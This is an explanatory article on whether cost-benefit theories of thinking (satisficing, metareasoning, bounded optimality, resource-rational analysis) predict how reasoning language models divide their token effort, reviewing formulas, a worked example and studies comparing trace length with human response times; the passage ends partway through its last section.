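# Do bounded-optimality models predict how reasoning models allocate effort?

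## Reasoning models and the idea of thinking as a cost

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI popularised the approach with its o1 model in late 2024, and by 2026 most leading language models worked this way. Longer traces often improve answers but take more time and money to produce, and reasoning models often write too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have studied the same trade-off for decades, in people and in chess programs. Their theories, such as bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis, treat thinking as an action with a benefit and a cost. If reasoning models fit these theories, someone who knew the benefits and costs could predict how much a model will think.

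### How a model produces a trace, and what training rewards

A language model produces text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs its network on all the text so far, then adds the new token to the end. Whatever goes into the trace therefore becomes input for later steps, so the model can use a sum it worked out earlier or correct a mistake it has already written. Special markers usually separate the trace from the answer so that an interface can hide the trace. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) that these markers are cosmetic; a model would probably reason about as well without them. He also warns that the word "reasoning" describes a kind of output and does not mean that the models reason as people do.

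The best-known early recipe for training such a model is that of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. It relies on problems whose answers a computer can check. For mathematics, a symbolic calculator can compare the final result with the right one; for programming, a compiler or a set of tests can run the code. A correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the network's weights so that outputs like the successful ones become more likely. The full reward had two parts:

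R_total = R_accuracy + R_format

The format part of the reward rewarded the model for putting its trace between the markers. The model got no reward for the content of the trace. DeepSeek had tried to use the content in training but dropped the idea because it did not help. Rewarding the outcome was enough for the model to start explaining its steps, backtracking and correcting itself. A variant called R1-Zero learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone.

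The formula has no term for length, so a correct answer gets the same reward after 300 tokens as after 30,000, provided the longer attempt fits within the training run's maximum. Raschka reports that R1 generally writes very long responses even to simple prompts, and that it has no built-in switch to turn reasoning off. Many later developers penalize token use during training, which is one way to build the effort settings (low, medium, high) that users now choose from.

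The usual measure of a model's effort is the number of reasoning tokens it writes, and a budget is an upper limit on that number. Providers of commercial models generally bill by the token. Models generate tokens one at a time, so a trace twice as long takes roughly twice as long to arrive. Each token also requires another pass through a very large network, which uses electricity. The token count is an imperfect measure of computation because a larger model generally does more work per token, and because a user can also improve accuracy by running a model several times and taking a majority vote. Extra reasoning also has diminishing returns. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, Raschka shows that performance levels off at the higher effort settings, where extra reasoning can become uneconomical.

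### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking means generating tokens that don't improve accuracy, or that reduce it. Suppose a user asks a model for 7 + 5. The model writes 12 in its first line, then checks it by counting up from seven, and checks it again by splitting the five into three and two. The two checks are wasteful overthinking. If one of them goes wrong and the model changes its answer to 13, the overthinking is harmful.

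Underthinking means stopping, or dropping a promising approach, when further work would still be worth the effort. Suppose a model is asked whether two square numbers can add up to 2,027. It starts to look at remainders on division by 4, which would show within a few lines that they cannot. But it then drops this approach, tries pairs of squares more or less at random, and answers that such a pair probably exists.

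Neither definition depends on length alone. The random search for squares could run to 10,000 tokens and the model would still have underthought the problem, because it dropped the useful line of work. To diagnose either fault, an experimenter has to know what would have happened with fewer tokens, or with more tokens in a particular place. The point at which further work stops being worthwhile also depends on the user. It comes earlier for someone who needs a reply in two seconds than for someone who will wait overnight for a proof. Whether a model thinks too little therefore depends on what a correct answer is worth and what a token costs, and theories of limited rationality are attempts to make that dependence exact.

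### From satisficing to metareasoning

In the 1950s, economic theory usually assumed a decision-maker who could rank every outcome and compute the best course of action. The American social scientist Herbert Simon thought this was a hopeless description of people. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people actually have. He treated limits on computation as fixed conditions of the problem, alongside facts about the outside world, and wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism".

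One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it, without working out what another week of waiting would be worth. Simon pointed out that this procedure removes the need to estimate the cost of further information. He also tried a similar search on two chess positions, looking only for lines that led to a clearly won game. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and he found that he could manage with fewer than 100. In 1956 he named the strategy satisficing, and the wider view came to be known as bounded rationality. A satisficing reasoning model would stop at the first answer that passed some check, without estimating what the next thousand tokens might add.

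The psychologist John Anderson came at the matter from the side of the environment. Anderson, in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), asked whether one can predict the output of human cognition by assuming that it is an optimal response to the demands the environment makes. He called the method rational analysis. Its predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment, with no detailed theory of the mind's machinery, and it has six steps:

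1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Make minimal assumptions about computational limits.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare that behaviour with the experimental evidence.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and repeat.

People who wrote game-playing programs had to take step 3 more seriously, since a program that searches too long loses on time. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated the search itself as something to choose. This is called metareasoning, or reasoning about what to reason about. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) derived a formula for the expected value of one more step of search, and their program took the steps in order of estimated value. They developed the approach further in a 1991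 book, *Do the Right Thing*. The general quantity is now called the value of computation. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, summarise it as the expected improvement in the quality of a decision minus the cost of deliberating. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess player who does not bother to work out how to win after a stupid reply that the opponent is unlikely to make.

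To keep the calculations manageable, Russell and Wefald evaluated each step of search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption does not hold in general, because several steps can be worth taking together even when none of them would change the decision alone. Their program still soundly beat a standard search program at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both judged positions by the same rule. This suggests that a crude estimate of what is worth thinking about can be good enough to use.

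### Bounded optimality

Metareasoning, or deciding what to think about, is itself thinking and takes time. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), noted that this higher-level problem is often harder than the original one. Older ideals of rationality are no better as targets. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given what it knows, but no real machine can do that in a world of any complexity, because working out the best action takes time. Calculative rationality is a weaker standard that requires only that the agent eventually find the choice that would have been right when it started, so a chess program can meet it even if it takes 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

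Their solution was to stop judging single decisions, or single episodes of deliberation, and to judge the program that generates all of them. The definition needs a machine M, the finite set L_M of programs that M can run, a set of environments E with a probability for each, and an objective U that assigns a score to every possible history of the world. Running a program l on M produces some history in each environment, and V(l, M, E) is the average score of those histories, weighted by the probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is then

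l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L_M

A bounded-optimal program maximises the objective U in environment E among the programs that machine M can run. The definition was designed so that at least one program always meets it.

Such a program need not calculate whether more computation is worth the time while it runs. Russell and Subramanian place U outside the agent, as a statement of the problem the designer has to solve. A program may contain a representation of U, but the definition does not require one. Their running example is a machine that reads the address on a letter and must route the letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, with figures taken from another of their examples. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. If letters arrive every 6 seconds, the best program just runs the 5-second procedure.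 If they arrive every 8 seconds, it runs the 7-second procedure. Someone, or some process, had to weigh time against quality to pick the program, but the program itself does not measure time or represent its value.

Bounded optimality maps fairly directly onto reasoning models. The machine is the network's architecture, the hardware and the maximum length of a trace. A program is one setting of the weights, the environment is the mix of problems, and training takes the place of the designer. Training does not guarantee optimality, because it adjusts the weights in small steps towards higher reward and can stop well short of the best setting. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a trained model is close to bounded-optimal.

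### Resource-rational analysis

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths brought the idea back to psychology by combining it with Anderson's method. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), the analyst specifies the mind's elementary operations and what each one costs, whereas Anderson kept assumptions about computational limits to a minimum. The analyst then derives the procedure that best trades accuracy against those costs, tests it against data, and refines the assumptions where it fails. The cost of thinking includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

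Lieder and Griffiths say explicitly that people never have to solve this optimisation problem themselves. They argue that for most decisions, evolution, learning and cognitive development have already found a workable procedure, which may be very simple. Satisficing can be the optimal policy for certain problems in which information is costly. By the theory's standard, people can also think too much. In one common experiment, people watch moving dots and judge whether more of them are going left or right, with rewards that depend on both speed and accuracy. Researchers calculated how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn the most per second, and people tend to gather more than that.

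It is debatable how much such findings count for or against the theory. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for generating precise models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. An analyst who can revise the assumed goals and costs after seeing the data can make much behaviour appear optimal for something. This is harder to do with reasoning models, at least in principle, because the developers wrote the reward down and some of them published it.

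### Three versions of the hypothesis

The claim that reasoning models allocate effort optimally can mean different things, because the reward that developers wrote down may differ from what users want. Effort can be *optimal for the user*, meaning best given the user's goals and costs, or *optimal for the training reward*, meaning best given what training rewarded, whether or not users want it.

R1's long replies to simple prompts show why the difference matters. To the extent that the extra text does not improve the answer, it is evidence against *optimal for the user*, because the user waits and pays for text that doesn't help. It is compatible with *optimal for the training reward*, since R1's reward did not penalize length. But this is weak support, because a short correct reply would have earned the same reward. The lack of a penalty explains why training did not remove the extra text,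 but not why R1 produced it in the first place. Harmful overthinking is stronger evidence. A model that abandons a correct answer loses the reward and also fails the user, so if it does this regularly on problems like those in training, that counts against both versions.

Another version is *weighing costs during the run*, in which the model itself estimates, while reasoning, whether it is worth continuing. The letter-sorting machine shows that a program can be optimal without making such estimates, and a model could also make them badly. Finding that models write more on harder problems does not show that they make these estimates, because a learned link between how a problem looks and the typical trace length would produce the same pattern.

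The fact that models respond to effort settings is also weak evidence. Raschka explains that developers train this response, either by varying the penalty per token along with the label in the prompt or by showing the model examples of the desired length, and the same instruction would not have the same effect on an arbitrary model. Better evidence would come from holding the problem fixed and testing conditions that training did not cover, such as an unfamiliar price per token stated in the prompt or a reward for the correct answer that changes halfway through.

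## What a cost-benefit model of thinking predicts

Calculating how many tokens a model should use on a problem requires a way to value further thinking, a curve for how accuracy grows with tokens, and a price per token. The predictions then follow from basic calculus.

### The value of one more step

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives the value of one more unit of thinking as

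mVOC(s_t) = E[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | s_t] − κ

Here s_t is the thinker's state after t units of work, which for a reasoning model is roughly the problem plus the trace so far. V(s_t) is the expected payoff from stopping there and giving the best answer available. E[...] averages over the possible results of the next unit of work, and κ is the penalty for doing that unit. The thinker should continue while the total is positive and stop when it turns negative.

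Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and every thousand tokens used subtracts 0.01. If a reasoning model would be right 70% of the time by answering now and 73% of the time after another thousand tokens, the net value of continuing is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, so it should continue. Later, when its accuracy has reached 90%, another thousand tokens would add only 0.4 percentage points. The net value is then 0.004 − 0.01 = −0.006, so it should answer. Further thinking is useful only if it might improve the answer, so the model should skip any check that would leave the answer unchanged whatever the result.

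### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

Like Russell and Wefald's game-playing program, the formula values the next step as if it were the last. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, point out that this gives the right stopping point when each step adds less than the one before, but leads to too little thinking otherwise. Their example is an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that is then hit would do great harm, so one reassuring simulation may not justify leaving people where they are, while two or more could.

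The same thing happens in a much simpler problem from their paper. An agent has to predict whether a stock will go up or down, and gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. It starts with no idea of the probability of "up", but can take random draws, each at a cost, that come out "up" with that probability. After one draw of "up", the chance of "up" is 2/3, so predicting "up" is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. One more draw cannot make "down" the better guess. A second "up" raises the chance to 3/4, and a "down" brings it back to 1/2, where the two guesses are equally good. The average value after the draw is still 1/3, so an agent that looks only one step ahead stops here, however small the cost of a draw. But two more draws can change the prediction if both come out "down". They raise the average value to 0.4, so taking both is worthwhile whenever a draw costs less than about 0.033.

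Callaway and colleagues instead used a learned rule that combined the one-step value with the value of perfect information, which is what the agent would gain by knowing the truth. On the stock problem, this rule scored within 5.2% of the best possible policy at every penalty per draw they tried, and it beat the one-step rule by 20% on average. The one-step value alone was enough to predict the true value of another draw when the penalty was large, but the prediction needed both quantities when the penalty was small, so looking only one step ahead is a particular problem when thinking carries little penalty.

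Reasoning models often face problems of this kind. Suppose the first five thousand tokens of a proof establish facts that don't improve the answer on their own, and the sixth thousand raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 90%. If a correct answer is still worth 1 and each thousand tokens still costs 0.01, each of the first five steps looks like a loss of 0.01, and a model that looked only one step ahead would never start. But the six steps together cost 0.06 and raise the expected value of the answer by 0.8. The full rule is to continue if the expected gain from some plan of further work exceeds its expected cost, counting plans that allow the model to stop partway.

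Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the one-step rule never continues computing when the optimal policy would stop, though it may stop too early.

They also proved that the expected number of steps under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. For the model that is 70% likely to be right, perfect information is worth 0.3, so at 0.01 per thousand tokens it should write no more than 30,000 further tokens on average. A single optimal run can still be much longer. If new evidence keeps cancelling out the old, the model returns to its original uncertainty, and continuing is as worthwhile as it was at the start. One very long trace is therefore weak evidence of bad allocation, and a tester needs averages over many runs.

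### A worked example

One of the simplest response curves with diminishing returns gives the chance of a correct answer after t thousand tokens as

p(t) = a(1 − e^(−kt))

The ceiling a is the chance of success with unlimited thinking, and k sets how fast the curve approaches it. One interpretation is that a is the chance that the model can solve the problem at all, and that when it can, it takes 1/k thousand tokens on average to find the solution.

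Let a correct answer be worth v and a thousand tokens cost c. The net benefit is v·p(t) − ct, and its slope is vak·e^(−kt) − c. Setting the slope to zero gives the best amount of effort:

t* = (1/k) ln(vak/c)

This holds if vak, the rate of return on the first tokens, is greater than c. Otherwise, the problem is not worth starting and t* is zero. The table gives t* in thousands of tokens for four problems, with c = 0.01.

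| Problem | a | k | t* if v = 1 | Chance of success at that point | t* if v = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.99 | 2 | 2.6 | 98.5% | 3.8 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.2 | 14.5 | 85% | 26 |
| Hard | 0.5 | 0.03 | 13.5 | 17% | 90 |
| Very hard | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0 | 0% | 90 |

When a correct answer is worth 1, the model should spend slightly less effort on the hard problem than on the medium one, even though the hard problem takes far longer to solve. It should give up on the very hard problem at once, because it would solve it only 30% of the time even if it could go on forever, and those solutions would take 50,000 tokens on average. If a correct answer is worth 10, the model should spend about 90,000 tokens on the very hard problem.

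With c = 0, the slope never reaches zero, so the model should never stop. The example therefore implies that a model trained without a penalty on length, as DeepSeek-R1 was, should write up to its maximum length. But real response curves can go flat, and without a penalty all lengths on a flat stretch are equally good, so the theory doesn't predict a particular one.

Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda (2025), in *Pause before action*, simulated 500 people judging whether a grid was more than half black, each adjusting an estimate up to 150 times. With no cost of thinking, the net benefit peaked on average at around step 95 for a difficult grid and step 100 for an easy one, but individual peaks ranged from step 23 to step 150. When the researchers added a cost that rose steadily to half the maximum benefit, the average peak moved to step 23 for the difficult grid and step 28 for the easy one, and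 no individual peak came later than step 51.

The table assumes that the model picks a length in advance. A model that can recognise a solution when it finds one should stop there, and needs to choose only when to give up. The longer it searches without success, the more likely it is that the problem is out of reach. It should quit when the chance of success in the next stretch no longer covers the price, which happens at

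t_quit = (1/k) ln[a(vk − c) / (c(1 − a))]

On the medium problem with v = 1, this model stops trying after about 26,000 tokens, but it usually finishes much sooner. It succeeds 89% of the time and averages 7,000 tokens, half as many as the fixed-length policy, which succeeds less often. It averages about 540 tokens on the easy problem and about 20,000 on the hard one, and it still uses none on the very hard one.

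Under this policy, failed attempts are longer than successful ones on the same problem, because every failed attempt continues until the quitting point. Longer traces for wrong answers are therefore not enough to show that a model is wasting effort.

### The predictions

The example leads to three predictions.

1. **Effort rises with difficulty and then falls.** If problems differ only in k, effort peaks where the return on the first tokens is about 2.7 times the price (exactly, where vak = ec). Slower problems than that get less, and eventually nothing. If harder problems differ only in having a lower ceiling a, effort falls from the start, so a tester has to know how difficulty changes the curve. A test that uses only fairly easy problems will find just the rise, which the rival "compute law", with effort proportional to the number of steps a problem needs, also predicts.

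2. **Effort rises with the stakes and falls with the price.** Only the ratio v/c matters, so doubling the price has the same effect as halving the value of a correct answer. Where a problem is still worth attempting, doubling the price removes (ln 2)/k thousand tokens. That is about 350 tokens on the easy problem and 3,500 on the medium one. On the hard problem it removes all 13,500, because the problem is no longer worth starting. A model that cut every trace by the same percentage would be responding to the price, but not in the way the theory predicts.

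3. **Under a shared budget, the value-weighted marginal return is equal across all the problems worked on.** The marginal return is the slope of the response curve, and weighting it means multiplying it by what a correct answer to that problem is worth. If one problem had a higher weighted return than another, moving some tokens to it would improve the total. Suppose an exam consists of the four problems above, each worth 1, with 10,000 tokens for all of them. The best split is 2,000 tokens for the easy problem, 8,000 for the medium one and none for the others, which gives 1.69 correct answers on average. An equal split gives 1.39.

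These predictions apply to both *optimal for the user* and *optimal for the training reward*, though the values of v and c may differ between the two. If training never varied the price, *optimal for the training reward* gives no reason to expect a model to respond to a new price in the prompt. *Weighing costs during the run* does give a reason to expect a response, if the model takes the stated price as its own cost.

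### The objection that any behaviour can be made to look optimal

Rearranging the formula for t* gives the ratio of value to price that would make any observed effort optimal:

v/c = e^(kt)/(ak)

Every positive t is optimal for some ratio of the value of a correct answer to the cost of tokens. For example, writing 10,000 tokens on the easy problem is optimal if a correct answer is worth about 245 million times as much as a thousand tokens. If a thousand tokens cost one cent, the answer is worth about $2.5 million. That figure is absurd, but a defender of the theory could still say that a correct answer is worth an enormous amount to the model, or that tokens cost it almost nothing.

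Psychologists have had this argument about Bayesian models, which treat perception and judgement as near-optimal uses of uncertain evidence. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, called these models "significantly unconstrained", partly because modellers generally had no measurements to support their assumptions about the environment. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, collected cases in which they thought modellers had adjusted their assumptions to fit the results. In one case, modellers explained why objects seem slower at low contrast by assuming that people expect things to move slowly. Other experiments then found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast. Defenders of the model replied that it could fit this result too if it assumed a different expectation about high speeds.

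Bowers and Davis also discuss football goalkeepers, who save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet nearly always jump early. One group of researchers argued that jumping early is optimal because a goalkeeper feels worse about conceding a goal while standing still. Bowers and Davis thought this analysis was reasonable, but objected that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by treating saving penalties as the aim. They also argued that researchers rarely compare an optimal model with one in which people are just fairly good at the task, although the two make similar predictions.

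Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused a framework with a model. A model makes specific assumptions about one task, so an experiment can refute it, whereas a framework is a set of tools for building models and, like the germ theory of disease, can't be refuted by a single experiment. A framework succeeds if its models keep making new predictions that hold up. They added that neural-network models of the mind also have many adjustable parts, and that a Bayesian modeller at least has to state the assumptions openly.

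They said Bayesian modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal, but conceded that anyone who does make that claim needs strong constraints on the assumptions. Their example was a study of everyday predictions that measured how the relevant quantities are distributed in the world and then derived the optimal answers from those measurements. By their standard, the claim that reasoning models allocate effort optimally needs similarly strong constraints.

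In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) agreed that every kind of model has free parameters and that the question is whether the framework is productive. But they pointed out that a good fit is weak evidence for a model's particular assumptions, since other assumptions may fit just as well. They wanted modelers to compare their models with serious rivals and to make predictions that the rivals do not.

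The objection is right about single results explained after the fact, but it is weaker when the same assumptions have to cover many problems. If a model writes 14,500 tokens on the medium problem and 10,000 on the easy one, the first length is optimal only at a value-to-price ratio of 100, and the second only at a ratio of 245 million. If a correct answer is worth the same on both problems and the response curves are known, no single ratio fits both lengths, and the theory has failed.

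### What makes a test fair

The tester has to fix the objective and the cost in advance. Wang notes that the same expected improvement from another step could be worth different amounts to a person and a model. Training might also favour some feature of long responses whether or not it helps accuracy, in which case writing more could still have value under that objective after the answer had stopped improving. An analyst who infers from long traces that the objective rewards length, and then uses that objective to explain the same traces, repeats the goalkeeper argument. The tester can take the objective from a published training reward, or state a value and a cost in the prompt, as long as this happens before anyone sees the traces.

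The response curve also needs independent measurement. Simply plotting accuracy against the length of traces does not give it, because a model may write more on the runs that are going badly. Wang proposes assigning runs of the same model on the same problem to different token budgets at random, sampling many responses, and asking for a final answer in the same way whenever the reasoning ends or reaches the limit. The aim is to estimate

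p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

where B is the budget and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra computation is useful on average, even if many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, it adds little. One difficulty is that a model warned about its budget may work differently from one that gets cut off. The experimenter should therefore measure the curve under the same instructions as the main test, and on separate runs.

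Finally, the test needs a rival theory that makes a different prediction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, built one around a small prediction game. The learner sees numbered inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. Usually the labels switch from 0 to 1 at some threshold, with occasional random errors. When some labels don't fit, the learner can accept a penalty to consider a richer set of rules or to record a single exception. It can also wait for more evidence or carry on as before.

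The game is small enough to calculate the best one-off choice exactly. Li and colleagues also varied the price of the richer rules and the number of remaining rounds independently of the evidence. In one case, as the price rose from 0.5 to 16 with the observations held fixed, the best action changed from buying the richer rules to waiting, and then to recording an exception. The rival theory describes a learner that buys the richer rules whenever the evidence or the surprise passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the price, so the two theories make different predictions about the same observations.

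They then tested openly released language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Eleven versions of these models, answering without extended reasoning, behaved much like the fixed-threshold rival even when the prompt stated how much the richer rules would gain per round. Three models allowed to reason at length weighed that gain against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the right proportions. When the prompt gave only the observations, just one model finished its reasoning, and it still failed to estimate what the richer rules would gain.

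Usually nobody tells a model how much the next thousand tokens will help, so it has to estimate that benefit too. The experiment tested a single purchase and did not measure trace length, but the same design can be used with token prices stated in the prompt. Once an experimenter has measured the response curve on a problem, a model that allocates effort optimally should follow t* as the price changes, while a model that considers only difficulty would write about the same amount at every price.

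## Comparing reasoning traces with human thinking time

Response curves take a lot of work to measure, and nobody has measured them for most problems. Human thinking time is an easier guide to difficulty to obtain. If people and reasoning models both put effort where the benefit justifies it, models should usually produce long traces on the problems that slow people down.

A team led by Evelina Fedorenko at MIT tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (Andrea de Varda et al., *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2025). An early version of the paper covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published one covers seven: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (A is taller than B, B is taller than C), intuitive judgements about everyday situations, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC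 puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

The researchers recorded how long people took to answer and counted the tokens that DeepSeek-R1 wrote on the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they did not time the model because its speed depends more on the hardware than on the problem.

Trace length rose with human response time within each task. The average within-task correlation was 0.57 (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none), according to Hu and Wang (2026) in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, gives a range from 0.34 to 0.89. When de Varda and colleagues compared task averages, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic had the shortest human response times and the shortest R1 traces, and ARC had the longest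 of both. Five other open models showed similar patterns.

The 0.97 is less informative than the within-task figure because it is based on only seven points, one per task, and the tasks differ greatly in how much there is to read and write. The within-task figure means that human time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length among problems of the same kind.

This result agrees with the cost-benefit model's first prediction, at least where effort should rise with difficulty. But the rival "compute law" predicts the same rise. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that wrote ten times too much on every problem would correlate just as well with human thinking time as one that wrote the right amount.

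### The exchange in PNAS

Three critical letters followed in PNAS in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to all of them. Hu and Wang describe the objections and replies.

In *No deep insights into the alignment between human and deep learning reasoning processes*, Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism, and compared a bird with a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is a fact about behaviour and needs an explanation whatever the mechanisms are. Dujmović's objection does little to weaken bounded optimality, which doesn't claim that people and models think in the same way. Davidson points out that two very different machines can end up spending effort on the same problems if each has adapted to those problems. However, a match between two systems can't show that either has adapted well, since both might overthink the same problems.

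In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning experimentally by varying the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. They also found long traces for trivial questions such as 2 + 2, and concluded that trace length may reflect a learned habit of wordiness. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and grow with specific sources of difficulty, such as the number of digits in a sum. They argued that the 2 + 2 example shows only that a model writes some minimum amount on any question.

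A model can be habitually wordy and still write more when an arithmetic problem is harder, so both sides have a point. Whether the extra words are *optimal for the user* depends on whether they improve the answer. Arithmetic is a poor test of this because the reasoning models in de Varda and colleagues' data got every arithmetic problem right. Extra tokens could not have raised accuracy there, so any that a model wrote after it had reliably solved the problem were wasted.

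Yueqing Hu, in *"Thinking traces" in large reasoning models*, raised a different worry, that traces may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce later text but doesn't necessarily record the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to measure effort. People's spoken accounts of their own thinking are not transparent either.

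This reply works for the cost side of the theory, since a user pays for every token whatever it contains, but less well for the benefit side. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, which read information from a network's internal activity, and found that models sometimes keep writing after a probe can already read their final answer. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) experimented with models they trained from scratch and questioned whether trace length reflects difficulty at all. Their subtitle calls the correlation "brittle". Hu suggested manipulating trace length while monitoring accuracy, which would measure the benefit directly.

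### Does the match change with the effort setting?

In May 2026, Hu and Tianhong Wang ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort settings on six of the seven tasks, leaving out ARC. If extra computation made a model's effort follow difficulty more closely, the match with people should improve from the low setting to the high one. If low effort caused underthinking and high effort caused overthinking, the match should be best at medium.

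Hu and Wang found neither pattern. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at every effort setting. The average match within tasks, on a transformed scale, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. A Bayesian test of whether the setting made a difference favoured no difference but was inconclusive, partly because it used only twelve pairs of correlations. They inferred that the setting limits the length of the reasoning, and that training fixes how the model divides its effort among problems.

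The result supports this reading only weakly. On some tasks, including arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang had written in their methods that an unchanged match would be uninformative in that case. Even a large change in length might not have shown up, because they correlated the logarithms of tokens and times. Tripling the length of every trace adds the same amount to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

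On harder questions, the effort setting also changes when a model commits to an answer. A length cap alone would cut off long traces and leave the rest unchanged. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, gave the same two models 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They compared answers from finished low- or medium-effort runs with answers from high-effort runs on the same questions, cut off at the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. At short lengths, this was mostly because the lower-effort runs had finished and the high-effort runs had not. High effort could reach better final accuracy if it had time to finish.

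Training may still have fixed the policy, because a fixed policy can include different responses to "low" and "high". As Raschka explained, developers train models to respond to these labels. Hu and Wang also cite earlier work by Hu and others on models that learned by copying another model's traces. The teachers, trained with reinforcement learning, had an average correlation with human times of 0.64. Their students wrote in the same extended style but reached only 0.34, so the kind of training makes a large difference to how a model divides its effort. None of this requires a model to consider during the run whether more computation is worthwhile, and the best letter-sorting program didn't do so either.

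Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are better evidence that the models are not just uniformly wordy. They compared addition with subtraction, sums that need a carry with sums that don't, three numbers with two, and two-digit numbers with one-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder problems got longer traces. People took reliably longer on sums with a carry when the sums were written in digits but not when they were written in words, and gpt-oss-120b showed the same difference. However, a model that simply wrote out the steps of each sum would produce most of these results, because longer sums have more steps.

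### Stories and social media posts

A model might learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever one appears, without doing any extra search. Arthur (2026) reduced this possibility in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* by using problems with no such formal clues. Each of the 160 problems gave the start and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. One story starts with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance.

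Arthur timed 120 people and ran seven reasoning models. Item length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time, so reading time could account for much of a raw correlation between token count and human time. With length controlled, the correlations between token count and human time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training that Arthur prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20, and the difference between it and R1 was not statistically significant. Some of the match may therefore come from ordinary language modelling rather than reasoning training. Averaging over 25 runs raised the correlation for gpt-oss-20b from 0.41 to 0.55, which suggests that the length of a single trace is noisy.

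Davidson studied judgements with no correct answer and set their difficulty in advance. 1,854 people and six reasoning models saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which one more clearly broke a hate speech policy. The choice is easy if only one post contains a racist slur. When both contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. The correlation between human time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over each combination of slurs.

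The models' effort therefore changed in the same direction as people's, but by much more in some cases. It is also unclear whether either group allocated its effort well. If two posts are about equally bad, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so a moderator who took the effort of thinking into account might decide such cases quickly.

### Han-yu Wang's comparison of successes and failures

All of these studies measure which problems get more effort. Han-yu Wang, whose formula for the value of another step appeared earlier, calls this *difficulty registration*, meaning that effort varies with how hard the problems are. *Deliberation allocation* is how an agent distributes further work once it has run into difficulty. Two students might both spend longest on question 9, one because she is making progress and the other because he can't bring himself to move on. Their times could match across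 the whole exam even though they allocate effort quite differently.

To separate the two, Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues released for three of the tasks, with six reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3 as a comparison. H-ARC contains 4,091 human attempts at 400 ARC puzzles. INTUIT has 144 vignettes that call for physical or social intuition. Cortes, named after the researcher who published the human data, has yes-or-no questions about relations.

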